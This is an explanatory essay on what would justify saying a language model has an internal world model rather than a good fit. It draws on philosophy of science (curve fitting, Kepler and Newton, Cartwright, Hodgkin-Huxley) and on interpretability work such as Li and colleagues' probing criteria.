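# What would justify saying that a language model has a world model rather than a good fit

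## What is being claimed when a language model is said to have a world model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. They write working programs, explain the tides and give street directions, and researchers disagree about what makes this possible. Some think training on text leaves a model of the world inside the network, because the text is about the world. Others think the network fits the regularities of the text, and that nothing inside it stands for tides or streets.

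*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". In this dispute, a world model is an internal structure in a network that corresponds to the states of some domain, such as the pieces on a board, and that the network uses to produce its output. In stronger senses, the structure also corresponds to how those states change. The deflationary alternative is that the network has only a good fit. A good fit is accurate prediction on data like the training data, whatever mechanism produces it.

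### How a language model works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The layer then processes each vector separately with a small feedforward network.

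Neither job replaces the vector; each adds to it. If $x_\ell$ is the vector at some token after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell,$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever the next layer computes from the vectors at this token and the ones before it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and often treat it as a workspace that all the layers share: an early layer adds something, and a later layer picks it up. The numbers that a network computes at some layer while processing an input are its activations. If there is a map or a game board inside a language model at work, it has to be somewhere in the activations. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities.

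The network's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Training runs through an enormous number of token sequences $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Companies usually go on to adjust the finished predictor, for instance with human rankings of its answers, but the dispute is mostly about what next-token prediction leaves behind. Notice that the formula contains only tokens. Nobody tells the network where the pieces stand or who is in the room. The tokens need not be words, either: the same procedure works on the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi. Researchers like such small cases because they know exactly what world lies behind the sequence.

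### Mental models, simulators and structures nobody asked for

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out actions before taking them. For Craik, a model is a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies into a sum that rises and falls as the water does. To predict with such a device, a person translates the outside process into positions of the machine, runs the machine, and translates the result back. Craik thought nervous systems might do the same, and that any working model, being an analogy, must break down somewhere.

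Engineers later built world models deliberately. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, a world model is a learned simulator of the agent's surroundings. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. One network compressed each screen into 64 numbers, and a second predicted the next 64 from the current ones and the player's action. They trained a small controller using only these predictions, then moved it to the real game, where it survived about 1,100 time steps. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

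That success depended on how much randomness they put into the dream. With very little, the controller scored 2,086 in the dream and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of random play. The monsters in that version of the dream never fired, so the controller had no practice at dodging fireballs.

Nobody has to search for a world model of this kind because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, its designers decide where it sits and how it learns. Li et al. also note that "world model" here refers to a whole network, named for its job, and that such a network need not contain a world model in the internal sense.

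In the internal sense, a world model is a structure that may form inside a network as a by-product of predicting the next token. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish such models from simulators that engineers train explicitly. The standard example is a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, where researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Arguments over whether a language model "has a world model" are usually about this internal sense, or should be.

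Two other uses of the phrase confuse the argument. *From Tokens to States* (2026) fits every language model into the reinforcement-learning definition by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token as the transition from one state to the next. This is formally right, but an untrained network with random parameters also meets this definition, so having a world model in this sense doesn't explain why a model predicts well. *From Word to World* (2025) uses the term for behaviour, namely that language models trained to predict what happens next in text-based environments can do so over long stretches. This ability is useful, but it doesn't show what inside the network produces it.

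Even in the internal sense, the claim can be modest or very strong. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes how the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can answer. A lookup table answers a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also gives their positions at other times. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Finding something like a map inside a network does not show that the network contains a simulator, and a good deal of the disagreement arises because one side claims that language models contain the former while the other denies that they contain the latter.

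### The case that it is all surface

The sceptical view got its best-known name, "stochastic parrots", in 2021 from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine, without reference to meaning. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender still describes these systems as modelling "which bits of words tend to co-occur". She developed the argument for this view with Alexander Koller and repeats it in lecture slides (Bender 2024). It defines form as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. The training data contain only form, so on this view a network has nothing from which it could learn meaning.

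Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company AMI Labs is building world models by means other than language models, argues from an engineering perspective that language models simply predict text and do not truly understand the world (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of the current systems that act in the world can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). For LeCun, a world model takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. This is the kind of simulator used in reinforcement learning, so finding a representation of an Othello board in a language model's activations would not, by itself, show him to be wrong.

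An earlier case also supports the sceptics. Mitchell describes a language model from 2019 that did very well at judging whether one sentence implies another, but relied on superficial cues such as how many words the two sentences shared. Its accuracy collapsed on pairs where those cues didn't help.

Millière and Buckner reject the inference that a system cannot model anything because it only predicts tokens or only multiplies matrices, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The low-level description may be true, but it rules out the high-level one only if someone shows that a system of this kind cannot have the capacity in question.

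There is also a positive argument, based on what prediction requires. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas uses an old story in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top: "He has a top. He will ..." What plausibly follows depends on who owns what and how Jack would react to a second top. Millière and Buckner give a more general version, also from Andreas. Causes outside a text, including its author's knowledge and aims, produce it, and representing those causes may be the most compact way to predict the text. Similarly, someone continuing the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better with the concept of a prime number than with a memorised list. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted by Mitchell, holds the strong form of this view, that text is "a projection of the world" and a network that predicts it well enough is learning the world behind it.

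The positive argument shows that a world model would help, but not that training finds one. A network with billions of parameters can store a great many special rules, so it doesn't need to save space the way a person memorising primes does. Bender's argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. If it succeeds, it shows that a network trained on text cannot recover communicative intent, but a network could lack that completely and still keep track of where the pieces are on a board. Both sides therefore need evidence about actual trained networks, and the obvious evidence, how well they perform, is weaker than it looks.

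### A perfect table

Li and colleagues make the point with tic-tac-toe. A program could predict the board perfectly after any sequence of moves by looking the sequence up in a table. This is feasible because the game has just under 550,000 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games. With a second table listing the legal next moves for each sequence, the program could also do a language model's version of the task without error. It seems unreasonable to say that such a program has a model of the game.

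A program that keeps nine cells in memory and fills one in at each move would get the same score as the table on every test that tic-tac-toe allows. In one game, X takes the top left corner, O the centre and X the bottom right. In another, X takes the same two corners in the opposite order. Both games reach the same position, and the nine-cell program ends in the same internal state. The table, which has a row for each sequence of moves, has two separate rows that happen to agree. An error in one row would leave the other correct, whereas a fault in how the nine-cell program handles that position would show up in both games. All the sequences in the table lead to fewer than 5,500 distinct positions, but the table reflects this only through coincidental agreement between rows.

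In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A large team has written these replies in advance for everything anyone might say. Most philosophers agree that the machine would not be intelligent, however good its conversation.

A language model can't work purely by looking up sequences in a table, because there are far too many possible sequences in language, or even in Othello. But a network that isn't a table doesn't have to represent the board faithfully either. It might combine memorised parts of sequences with thousands of heuristics, each of which gives the right answer in a limited range of cases without representing the whole state. High accuracy on a test shows that errors are rare on inputs like the test's, and very different internal arrangements can produce that accuracy.

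### What to expect where no test was run

Even if the two tic-tac-toe programs never differ on the game, the difference between them matters because people use programs beyond the cases they have tested. If a game starts from a half-filled board, with no record of the moves that led there, the nine-cell program still works, but the table has no row for that case. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) reports a case of this with a real network. Researchers trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1 percent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have let it route around the closures.

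Nobody can test a language model on everything its users will type. An engineer who knows only the test score can expect it to hold as long as new inputs resemble the tested ones. Knowing that the network works from a faithful state gives the engineer some reason to expect sensible output in a new situation as well, because the state can represent that situation too. A world model doesn't guarantee sensible output, though, because it can be wrong in places, as the dream without fireballs was.

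### Two models to judge

The question of whether something is a real model or merely a good fit comes up twice in this kind of research, and the two cases are easy to confuse. The first concerns the network and its world. Mitchell gives the example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It fit photographs like those in its training set well, but it was a bad model of skin disease because it had come to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy. In those photographs, malignant lesions were more likely to have a ruler beside them.

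The same issue arises with the researcher and the network. To find out what a network represents, experimenters often use a probe, a simple function, usually linear, fitted to predict a fact about the world from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, they may report that the network represents the fact and uses it. That report is itself a model of the network, and it can fail just as the lesion network did. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the activations at some layer have two parts. The first contains a faithful copy of the state, but later layers use only the second. The probe predicts the state perfectly from the copy, yet the researcher would be wrong to say that the network uses this copy to produce its output. A probe can also fail because the network represents the state in a form the probe is too simple to detect, which leaves the researcher with a poor account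 of a network whose model is good.

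## How do a fitted curve, a phenomenological law and a mechanistic model differ?

Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries with circles moving on circles, and physiologists could calculate the shape of a nerve impulse before they knew how the current crossed the cell membrane. Philosophers of science have used such cases to examine what a formula's success shows about the thing it describes. A fitted curve is a formula whose free parameters someone has adjusted to match data, without claiming anything about what produced the data. A phenomenological law describes a stable regularity among observable quantities without identifying its cause. A mechanistic model has parts and dependencies that correspond to the causes at work in its target, so a person can use it to work out what would happen if one of those causes changed.

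### Ten points from a line

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is $y = 2x + 1$. Someone measures $y$ at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$ with an instrument whose errors are typically about 0.5, and gets 3.3, 4.5, 7.2, 9.6, 10.6, 12.9, 15.5, 16.3, 19.4 and 20.7. The straight line with the smallest total of squared misses is roughly $y = 1.98x + 1.12$, and it misses a typical point by about 0.4. A polynomial of degree nine, which adds terms in $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on up to $x^9$, has ten adjustable coefficients and can pass through all ten points exactly, so it fits these data better than the line does.

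At $x = 11$ the true value is 23. The line gives 22.9 and the polynomial gives −70.5. For equally spaced points, the next value of a degree-nine polynomial is a fixed weighted sum of the previous ten:

$$y_{11} = -y_1 + 10y_2 - 45y_3 + 120y_4 - 210y_5 + 252y_6 - 210y_7 + 120y_8 - 45y_9 + 10y_{10}.$$

If the measurements lay exactly on a line, these weights would extend it correctly. But an error of 0.1 in the sixth measurement shifts the answer by 25, and errors of typical size 0.5 in all ten typically shift it by about 215, so −70.5 was lucky. The polynomial's errors are much smaller where the data are. If someone repeated the ten measurements at the same places, it would typically miss the new values by about 0.7, compared with 0.55 for the line.

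The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate this kind of accuracy without repeating the measurements, and Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought his result into philosophy in 1994. For a family of curves $M$, the score is

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the best-fitting curve in the family and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards fit. The second takes off the amount of fit that extra parameters tend to buy by chasing noise. If the experimenter knows that the errors are around 0.5, the line scores −3.7 for fit, leaving out a constant that all the families share, and loses 2 for its two parameters, which makes −5.7. Adding an $x^2$ term improves the fit by only 0.015 and costs another 1. The degree-nine polynomial scores 0 for its perfect fit and loses 10.

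The score is less helpful if the experimenter has to estimate the noise from the same ten points. A perfect fit then implies zero noise, the polynomial's likelihood grows without limit, and a penalty of ten can't offset it. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, points out that Akaike's theorem doesn't cover a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points, and prefers cross-validation. In cross-validation, the experimenter leaves out one point, fits the family to the rest, measures the error at the missing point, and repeats this for every point. But infinitely many degree-nine polynomials pass through any nine of the points, and they give different values at the tenth. Forster, who discusses the simpler case of a straight line through two points, concludes that such a family has no empirical success.

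Forster and Sober also noticed that one can freeze the ten coefficients at their fitted values and treat the resulting curve as a family with one member. This family has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so it scores 0 and beats the line. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* traces this problem to comparing models that nobody had a reason to consider before seeing the data. So one can't tell whether a formula is a fitted curve without knowing where its numbers came from. The chapter *Model Selection* argues more generally that simplicity is a stand-in for background facts. In this example, the relevant fact is that a line produced the points.

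### What it means to predict something new

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use two imaginary scientists to show when the origin of a theory matters. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory to fit them. Is Penny's theory more likely than Annie's to do well on the next batch of data?

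If someone can compute the Akaike scores of both theories, those scores are enough to choose between them, and it is irrelevant who predicted what. But suppose an outsider knows only that Penny predicted what Annie accommodated. Penny's success is then evidence that she avoided overfitting, which means fitting the noise along with the pattern, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains, Hitchcock and Sober leave open how often real science resembles each case. They claim that accommodation is a defective method only when it has no guard against overfitting.

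Machine-learning engineers follow Penny's method when they train a network on some data and test it on the rest. They can't rely on counting parameters, because a large network can match noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) observes that this is puzzling only if you expect simpler models to generalise better. A good score on held-out data shows that the network has learned something more stable than noise.

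Akaike's score, cross-validation and a held-out test all estimate accuracy on new data from the same source. Forster defines predictive accuracy by imagining new samples from the same segment of a planet's path. These methods can therefore show that a fit is good, or reveal that a model fits its original data closely only because it has spare parameters. They do not identify what produced the data or show what would happen if that changed.

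### Kepler's third law

Fit alone can't explain why astronomers were right to prefer Kepler's ellipses to Copernicus's circles. Forster explains that in a Copernican model, each planet moves on a circle whose centre may move on another circle. Adding a circle can only improve the fit, since the old model is the special case in which the new circle has radius zero. With enough circles, the model can match any finite set of observations as closely as anyone likes. Kepler's ellipses can't do that, because real orbits are only approximately elliptical.

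Kepler's first two laws could pass for skilled curve fitting. Under the first, each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and each ellipse has its own size, shape and orientation. Under the second, the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and each planet has its own period. The third law adds no parameters but relates the existing ones. If $R$ is a planet's average distance from the sun (strictly, half the long axis of its ellipse) and $T$ is the time it takes to complete an orbit, then $R^3/T^2$ is the same for every planet. With distances in astronomical units (the distance from Earth to the sun) and times in years, $R$ and $T$ are both 1 for Earth, so the constant is 1. Mars has $R = 1.524$ and $T = 1.881$, so $R^3$ and $T^2$ are both 3.54. Jupiter has $R = 5.203$ and $T = 11.86$, which give 140.9 and 140.7.

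Once one planet's orbit has set the constant in Kepler's third law, every other planet tests the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Worrall holds that evidence used to set a free parameter typically does not, on its own, support the theory's core, but evidence that follows without further adjustment does. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, provided evidence of the second kind. For its distance of 19.2 astronomical units, the law gives a period of 84 years, which matches the planet's actual period. Ellipses fitted separately to the known planets would not have predicted it.

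Ordinary cross-validation does not test this. Forster notes that when a statistician leaves out one observation of Mars and refits its ellipse, Kepler's third law plays no part in the calculation, and that with enough data an elaborate Copernican model might even score better than Kepler's. He suggests leaving out a whole planet instead. That would test whether the same relation holds for new cases without fresh adjustment, which is what distinguishes a phenomenological law from a collection of fitted curves.

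### Cartwright's reversal

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* that phenomenological laws describe the world more accurately than fundamental laws do. One of its essays, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, starts with gravity. By Newton's law, two bodies exert a force on each other proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. This is badly wrong as a description of the total force between an electron and a proton, because their electric attraction is about $10^{39}$ times stronger than their gravitational attraction.

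One repair is to restrict the law to cases where no other force acts. Cartwright accepts that this makes the law true, but it also makes it useless for explaining the behavior of charged objects. Another repair is to treat the law as describing one component of the total force. She denies that the components exist separately, since only the resultant force occurs and people "add" forces only on paper. Such a law explains complicated cases because scientists use it in the same form whether or not other causes are present, but for the same reason it doesn't describe what happens when other causes are present. She concludes that explanatory laws lose truth as they gain explanatory power.

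Engineers use laws such as Fick's, which dates from 1855 and states that the flow of a substance through a mixture is proportional to how steeply its concentration changes. Cartwright calls these laws phenomenological, and she thinks they too have limits. Fick's law holds only while one kind of cause is operating. If the temperature of a liquid also varies from place to place, that drives a flow of its own, called the Soret effect, and physicists have to modify the law for that specific case. They have no general method for modifying it in other cases.

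Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends fundamental laws against Cartwright. She has since narrowed the dispute. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, she says her book attacks the truth of certain very abstract principles, not realism, and her *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* names fundamentalism as the real enemy. Her argument offers a useful warning even to readers who don't accept her view of component forces. A phenomenological law can be true of everything anyone has observed, yet people may still need an explanatory law to work out the effect of a change, even if that law misdescribes many actual cases.

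### Doubling the sun

For a planet much lighter than the sun, Newton's theory gives

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}R^3,$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is a constant of nature. If $M$ is counted in units of the sun's actual mass, this becomes $T^2 = R^3/M$. Kepler's law is $T^2 = R^3$. For every planet in the solar system the two formulas give the same answer, because $M$ is always 1.

Suppose the sun were twice as heavy. A planet circling at one astronomical unit would take $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, of a year, but the constant fitted to our planets would still give one year. More observations of our planets, however precise, wouldn't help, because the planets all orbit the same sun, and we can't learn the effect of a quantity from data in which it never varies.

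Astronomers can't double the sun's mass, but they can observe bodies that orbit something else. Jupiter's moon Io orbits 0.00282 astronomical units from Jupiter. Kepler's law, with the constant from the planets' orbits around the sun, predicts a period of 1.3 hours for Io. The actual period is 42.5 hours, which is what Newton's formula gives for a central mass 1/1047 of the sun's.

Kepler's law can be fitted to Jupiter's moons by giving them their own constant, which corresponds to Jupiter's mass in Newton's theory. But in Newton's theory, that mass also determines how hard Jupiter pulls on Saturn and affects the length of Jupiter's own year. The exact formula adds the planet's mass to the sun's, so Jupiter should finish its orbit about two days sooner than Kepler's law implies. A constant fitted only to the moons implies neither effect. Forster argues that agreement between independent measurements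 of a quantity such as this mass is a further kind of empirical success, and that Newton gave it great weight in arguing for universal gravitation.

The philosopher James Woodward turned the difference into a test, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). An intervention, in his sense, changes one variable in a way that can affect the outcome only through that variable. A relationship is invariant if it still holds under at least some interventions. A barometer falls when a storm is approaching, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the relationship doesn't hold under that intervention. Lengthening a flagpole does lengthen its shadow, though lengthening the shadow by lighting the ground differently doesn't change the pole.

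Kepler's third law does better on this test than one might expect. If someone moved Earth out to four astronomical units and gave it the right speed for a circular orbit, about 15 kilometres per second, its year would last eight of ours, as the law implies. If they left its speed at the present 30 kilometres per second, it would leave the solar system for good, because the escape speed at that distance is about 21 kilometres per second. Kepler's laws don't predict this. They also don't cover a sun that doubles in mass overnight. Earth would then be moving too slowly to stay in its circular orbit and would drop into an ellipse with a period of 141 days. Newton's theory predicts both the escape and the new orbit.

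### The nerve impulse

The philosophy of mechanisms grew up mostly around biology, and its most disputed case is a set of equations from 1952. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were studying the action potential, the brief swing in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre, in the giant nerve fibres of squid. They wrote the total current $I$ across the fibre's membrane as

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + g_{K}n^4(V - V_K) + g_{Na}m^3h(V - V_{Na}) + g_L(V - V_L).$$

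Here $V$ is the voltage and $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by everything else. Each $g$ is a maximum conductance, or how easily current can pass at most, and each voltage with a subscript is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and describe how open the paths for potassium and sodium are. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers of these variables, and the rates at which the variables change, by fitting curves to measurements.

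Hodgkin and Huxley took those measurements while holding the voltage fixed, then used the equations to calculate the speed of a travelling impulse, which they hadn't fitted. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, calls the model an apparent dream case of explanation by law, since laws of physics and chemistry, together with the conditions in the fibre, yield the features of the impulse. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse, and Craver thinks they were right. Their equations describe how the conductances change but not what changes them. Biologists later found that proteins in the membrane, called ion channels, open and close to let particular ions through.

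*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) lists several ways a model can be useful without explaining. It may summarise data, sketch a mechanism and hide the gaps behind filler terms, or describe how something could work without settling whether it does work that way. In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed that a model must satisfy a model-to-mechanism mapping to count as explanatory. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. They allow the mapping to be partial.

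The 1952 model meets this standard only in part. The capacitance and the sodium current correspond to features of the membrane, but the fourth power of $n$ did not correspond to anything anyone had found at the time. Pharmacologists later showed that tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current, and setting $g_{Na}$ to zero in the equation correctly predicts that the fibre can't fire. But the equation has no term for the proteins, so if one of them changed, a physiologist would have to measure the altered fibre and refit the curves.

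Levy disputes Craver's verdict in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, arguing that the model leaves out the molecules deliberately and that this lets it explain how the behaviour of the whole cell results from many small events. Levy and Craver agree that molecular detail is missing but disagree about whether the equations need it. Both can be right about different questions, since the model explains why the impulse fails without sodium but not why a particular mutation makes it fail.

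### Causes without mechanisms, and explanations without maps

Newton declined to guess at the cause of gravity. His theory relates masses and distances to motions but describes nothing between the sun and Earth that transmits the pull. It easily passes Woodward's test but fails a strict demand for a mechanism, so "causal" and "mechanistic" don't mean the same thing. Some philosophers therefore argue for causal explanations that are tested by intervention but are not mechanistic. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) remark in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that much of this dispute depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism.

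The definition at the start of this section is broad enough to count the sun and planets, with their masses and distances, as the mechanism behind the length of a year, without explaining gravity. Every mechanistic model leaves something unexplained. A physiologist who explains the nerve impulse by ion channels takes the chemistry of proteins for granted. Franklin-Hall, a critic of the mechanists, reports in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that they ask for a largely true representation of how the system works but no particular form for it. Calling a model mechanistic therefore doesn't settle how much detail it has to include.

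Robert Batterman and Collin Rice raised a more radical objection in 2014, arguing that some models explain a system without mapping onto any mechanism in it. Their example from physics is a lattice gas, a simulation in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Averaged over large regions, these particles flow like a real fluid, even though water molecules don't sit on a grid. According to Batterman and Rice, we explain the flow by showing that most details make no difference to it, so a huge range of systems, including water and the lattice gas, must flow alike.

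Mechanists reply that in both the grid and the water, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve momentum, and the arrangement is symmetrical enough that no direction is special at large scales. Changing one of these features, for instance by letting collisions destroy momentum, changes the flow too. Batterman and Rice answer that a list of shared features doesn't explain why those features are enough. That seems right, but it adds a requirement for the explanation rather than a reason to drop the mapping. Someone who wants to know what would alter the flow still needs the shared features. The example does rule out requiring the mapping to cover even the smallest parts, because the correspondence can hold at the scale that matters for the question and fail below it.

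### Kinds or degrees?

The three classes differ mostly by degree. A relation can hold in one new case or in thousands, and under a few interventions or many. Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree, and a model can partly meet the mapping requirement. Different parts of one model can also belong to different classes. In Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations, for example, the currents are physically meaningful, but the rates were fitted.

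The one real break is that more data of the same sort can turn a poor curve into a good one, but can't reveal a dependence on something that never varied. The planets all orbit the sun, so to connect Kepler's constant to the sun's mass, somebody had to look at another central body or use knowledge from elsewhere, such as how things fall on Earth.

Asking which changes a model gets right is usually more informative than asking which class it is in. This is partly because the classes blur, while a question about a particular change has a definite answer. For example, a model either gives 0.71 years for the heavier sun or it doesn't.

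### From planets to networks

*From Observation to Insight* carries the distinction into machine learning. There Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that current systems mostly predict without explaining, and they propose to build "mechanistic world models" that would do both. They define a mechanism as a pair

$$m = (\mathcal{V}, f),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of entities with their properties and $f$ is the transformation by which those entities change. Prediction means running mechanisms forward, and explanation means finding them and putting them together. They count scientific laws as mechanisms with an exceptionally broad scope.

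Kepler's third law also has variables, $R$ and $T$, and a function connecting them, so it meets the bare definition as well as Newton's law does. A further condition, which Posner and colleagues impose elsewhere, separates the two: a mechanism should stay the same from one setting to another and allow local interventions. Their proposed training objective is meant to enforce this by adding up three penalties: one for complicated variables and mechanisms, one for failing to reuse the same mechanisms across settings, and one for bad predictions. The objective resembles Akaike's trade-off between fit and simplicity. The important addition is that the data come from several environments, such as the sun with its planets and Jupiter with its moons, so quantities that are constant in one can vary between them.

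Posner and colleagues present mixed evidence about existing networks. Protein language models are trained on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and researchers have found features inside them that correspond to known biological structures, such as the sites where other molecules bind. Networks trained on the activity of genes in single cells did worse. Their attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which, much as a barometer's reading is correlated with storms but doesn't cause them. These networks also predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did. Posner and colleagues regard networks trained on planetary orbits as the starkest case of prediction without the underlying mechanics.

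Posner and colleagues conclude from this record that explanatory structure can't simply be extracted after training and that designers have to encourage it during training. The failures support only the weaker claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such structure, and the protein results suggest that prediction sometimes produces at least part of it. The researchers allow that larger predictive models might acquire some of these properties through scale alone, and no existing system fully carries out their alternative.

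The same distinctions apply to a researcher's account of a network. A formula that predicts a network's errors from the length of the input may be only a fitted curve. The regular fall in a language model's loss as its developers add data and computing power is a phenomenological law, and a very useful one for planning training runs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, aims for a mechanistic model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behaviourally faithful accounts, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, describing the tic-tac-toe lookup table as a program with nine cells of memory would be behaviourally faithful but would get every step wrong.

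A mechanistic model can match a network's steps without tracking every number in it, just as we can explain a nerve impulse without tracking every ion. Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an organism, has mechanisms at several levels, and that there is no single correct way to divide it into parts. An account that describes whole layers can be as mechanistic as one that describes single neurons, if changing the parts it describes has the effects it predicts.

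## What must be true inside a network for it to contain a world model?

Anyone who claims that a network contains a world model has to name something inside the network, something in the world, and a relation between them that might have failed to hold. The relation is the hard part, because almost any two complicated things are related in some way. Li and colleagues therefore spend much of their paper ruling out relations that hold trivially. They define only what it takes to represent the current state of a world, and leave the effects of actions to later work.

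### Two routes from the world to the model

The world, $W$, can be a board game, a city or a group of people writing reviews. A network receives only an observation of the world, such as a text or a list of moves, and the function $\alpha$ turns a state of the world into an observation. The network is a function $f$ from a space $X$ of possible inputs to a space $Y$ of possible outputs. It can be split at any layer into two parts. The first part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, which form a space $Z$, and the second, $f_2$, turns those activations into the output.

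The candidate world model $M$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the contents of each square on a board. Someone who can see the world can write this description down directly, using a function $\varphi_1$. Someone who can see only the activations has to read it from them, using a function $g$, which is what a probe does. The activations contain the world model if both routes give the same result for every state $w$ of the world:

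$$\varphi_1(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons was among the best available predictors of whether a review was favourable. Here $W$ includes the reviewers and their moods, $\alpha$ is the writing and collecting of reviews, $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next character and $M$ is the reviewer's sentiment. A person who labels the review supplies $\varphi_1$, and $g$ depends only on that neuron. The routes agree when the neuron's value matches the label.

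They won't agree every time, since networks rarely compute anything perfectly. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation but add that a world model found this way explains only part of the network's behaviour. Heuristics may account for the rest.

### Why both maps have to be simple

If the two maps are unrestricted, every network meets the condition. For any function $g$ of the activations, we can define $\varphi_1$ as the result of observing the world, running the early layers and applying $g$, and the two routes then agree by construction. Requiring $\varphi_1$ to be simple prevents this, because $M$ then has to be something a person would recognise as a description of the world.

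$g$ should be simple for a different reason. A large network used as a probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board even if the activations were only a copy of the list of moves. Its success would show only that the moves determine the board and that the early layers haven't destroyed the information, so we would learn very little about the network.

Researchers therefore decide in advance which functions they will allow. They usually require $g$ to be linear, though sometimes it is the value of a single neuron or a very small network. The choice is harder for $\varphi_1$ because nobody has a mathematical description of people writing reviews. Li and colleagues suggest allowing any function a person can understand and apply, and admit that this is vague.

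### Learned, emergent, causal, local

A world model is *learned* if no function from the same simple class can compute it directly from the input. Otherwise, the world model may already have been in the data. For example, counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of some geography, and a long enough record of a single measurement can contain a copy of a whole physical system.

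The verdict depends on which class of functions we allow. If a function may read only one number, the sentiment neuron counts as learned, because no single character of a review reveals the reviewer's mood. But a weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "broken" predicts a review's sentiment fairly well, so a sceptic could reasonably ask how much the neuron adds.

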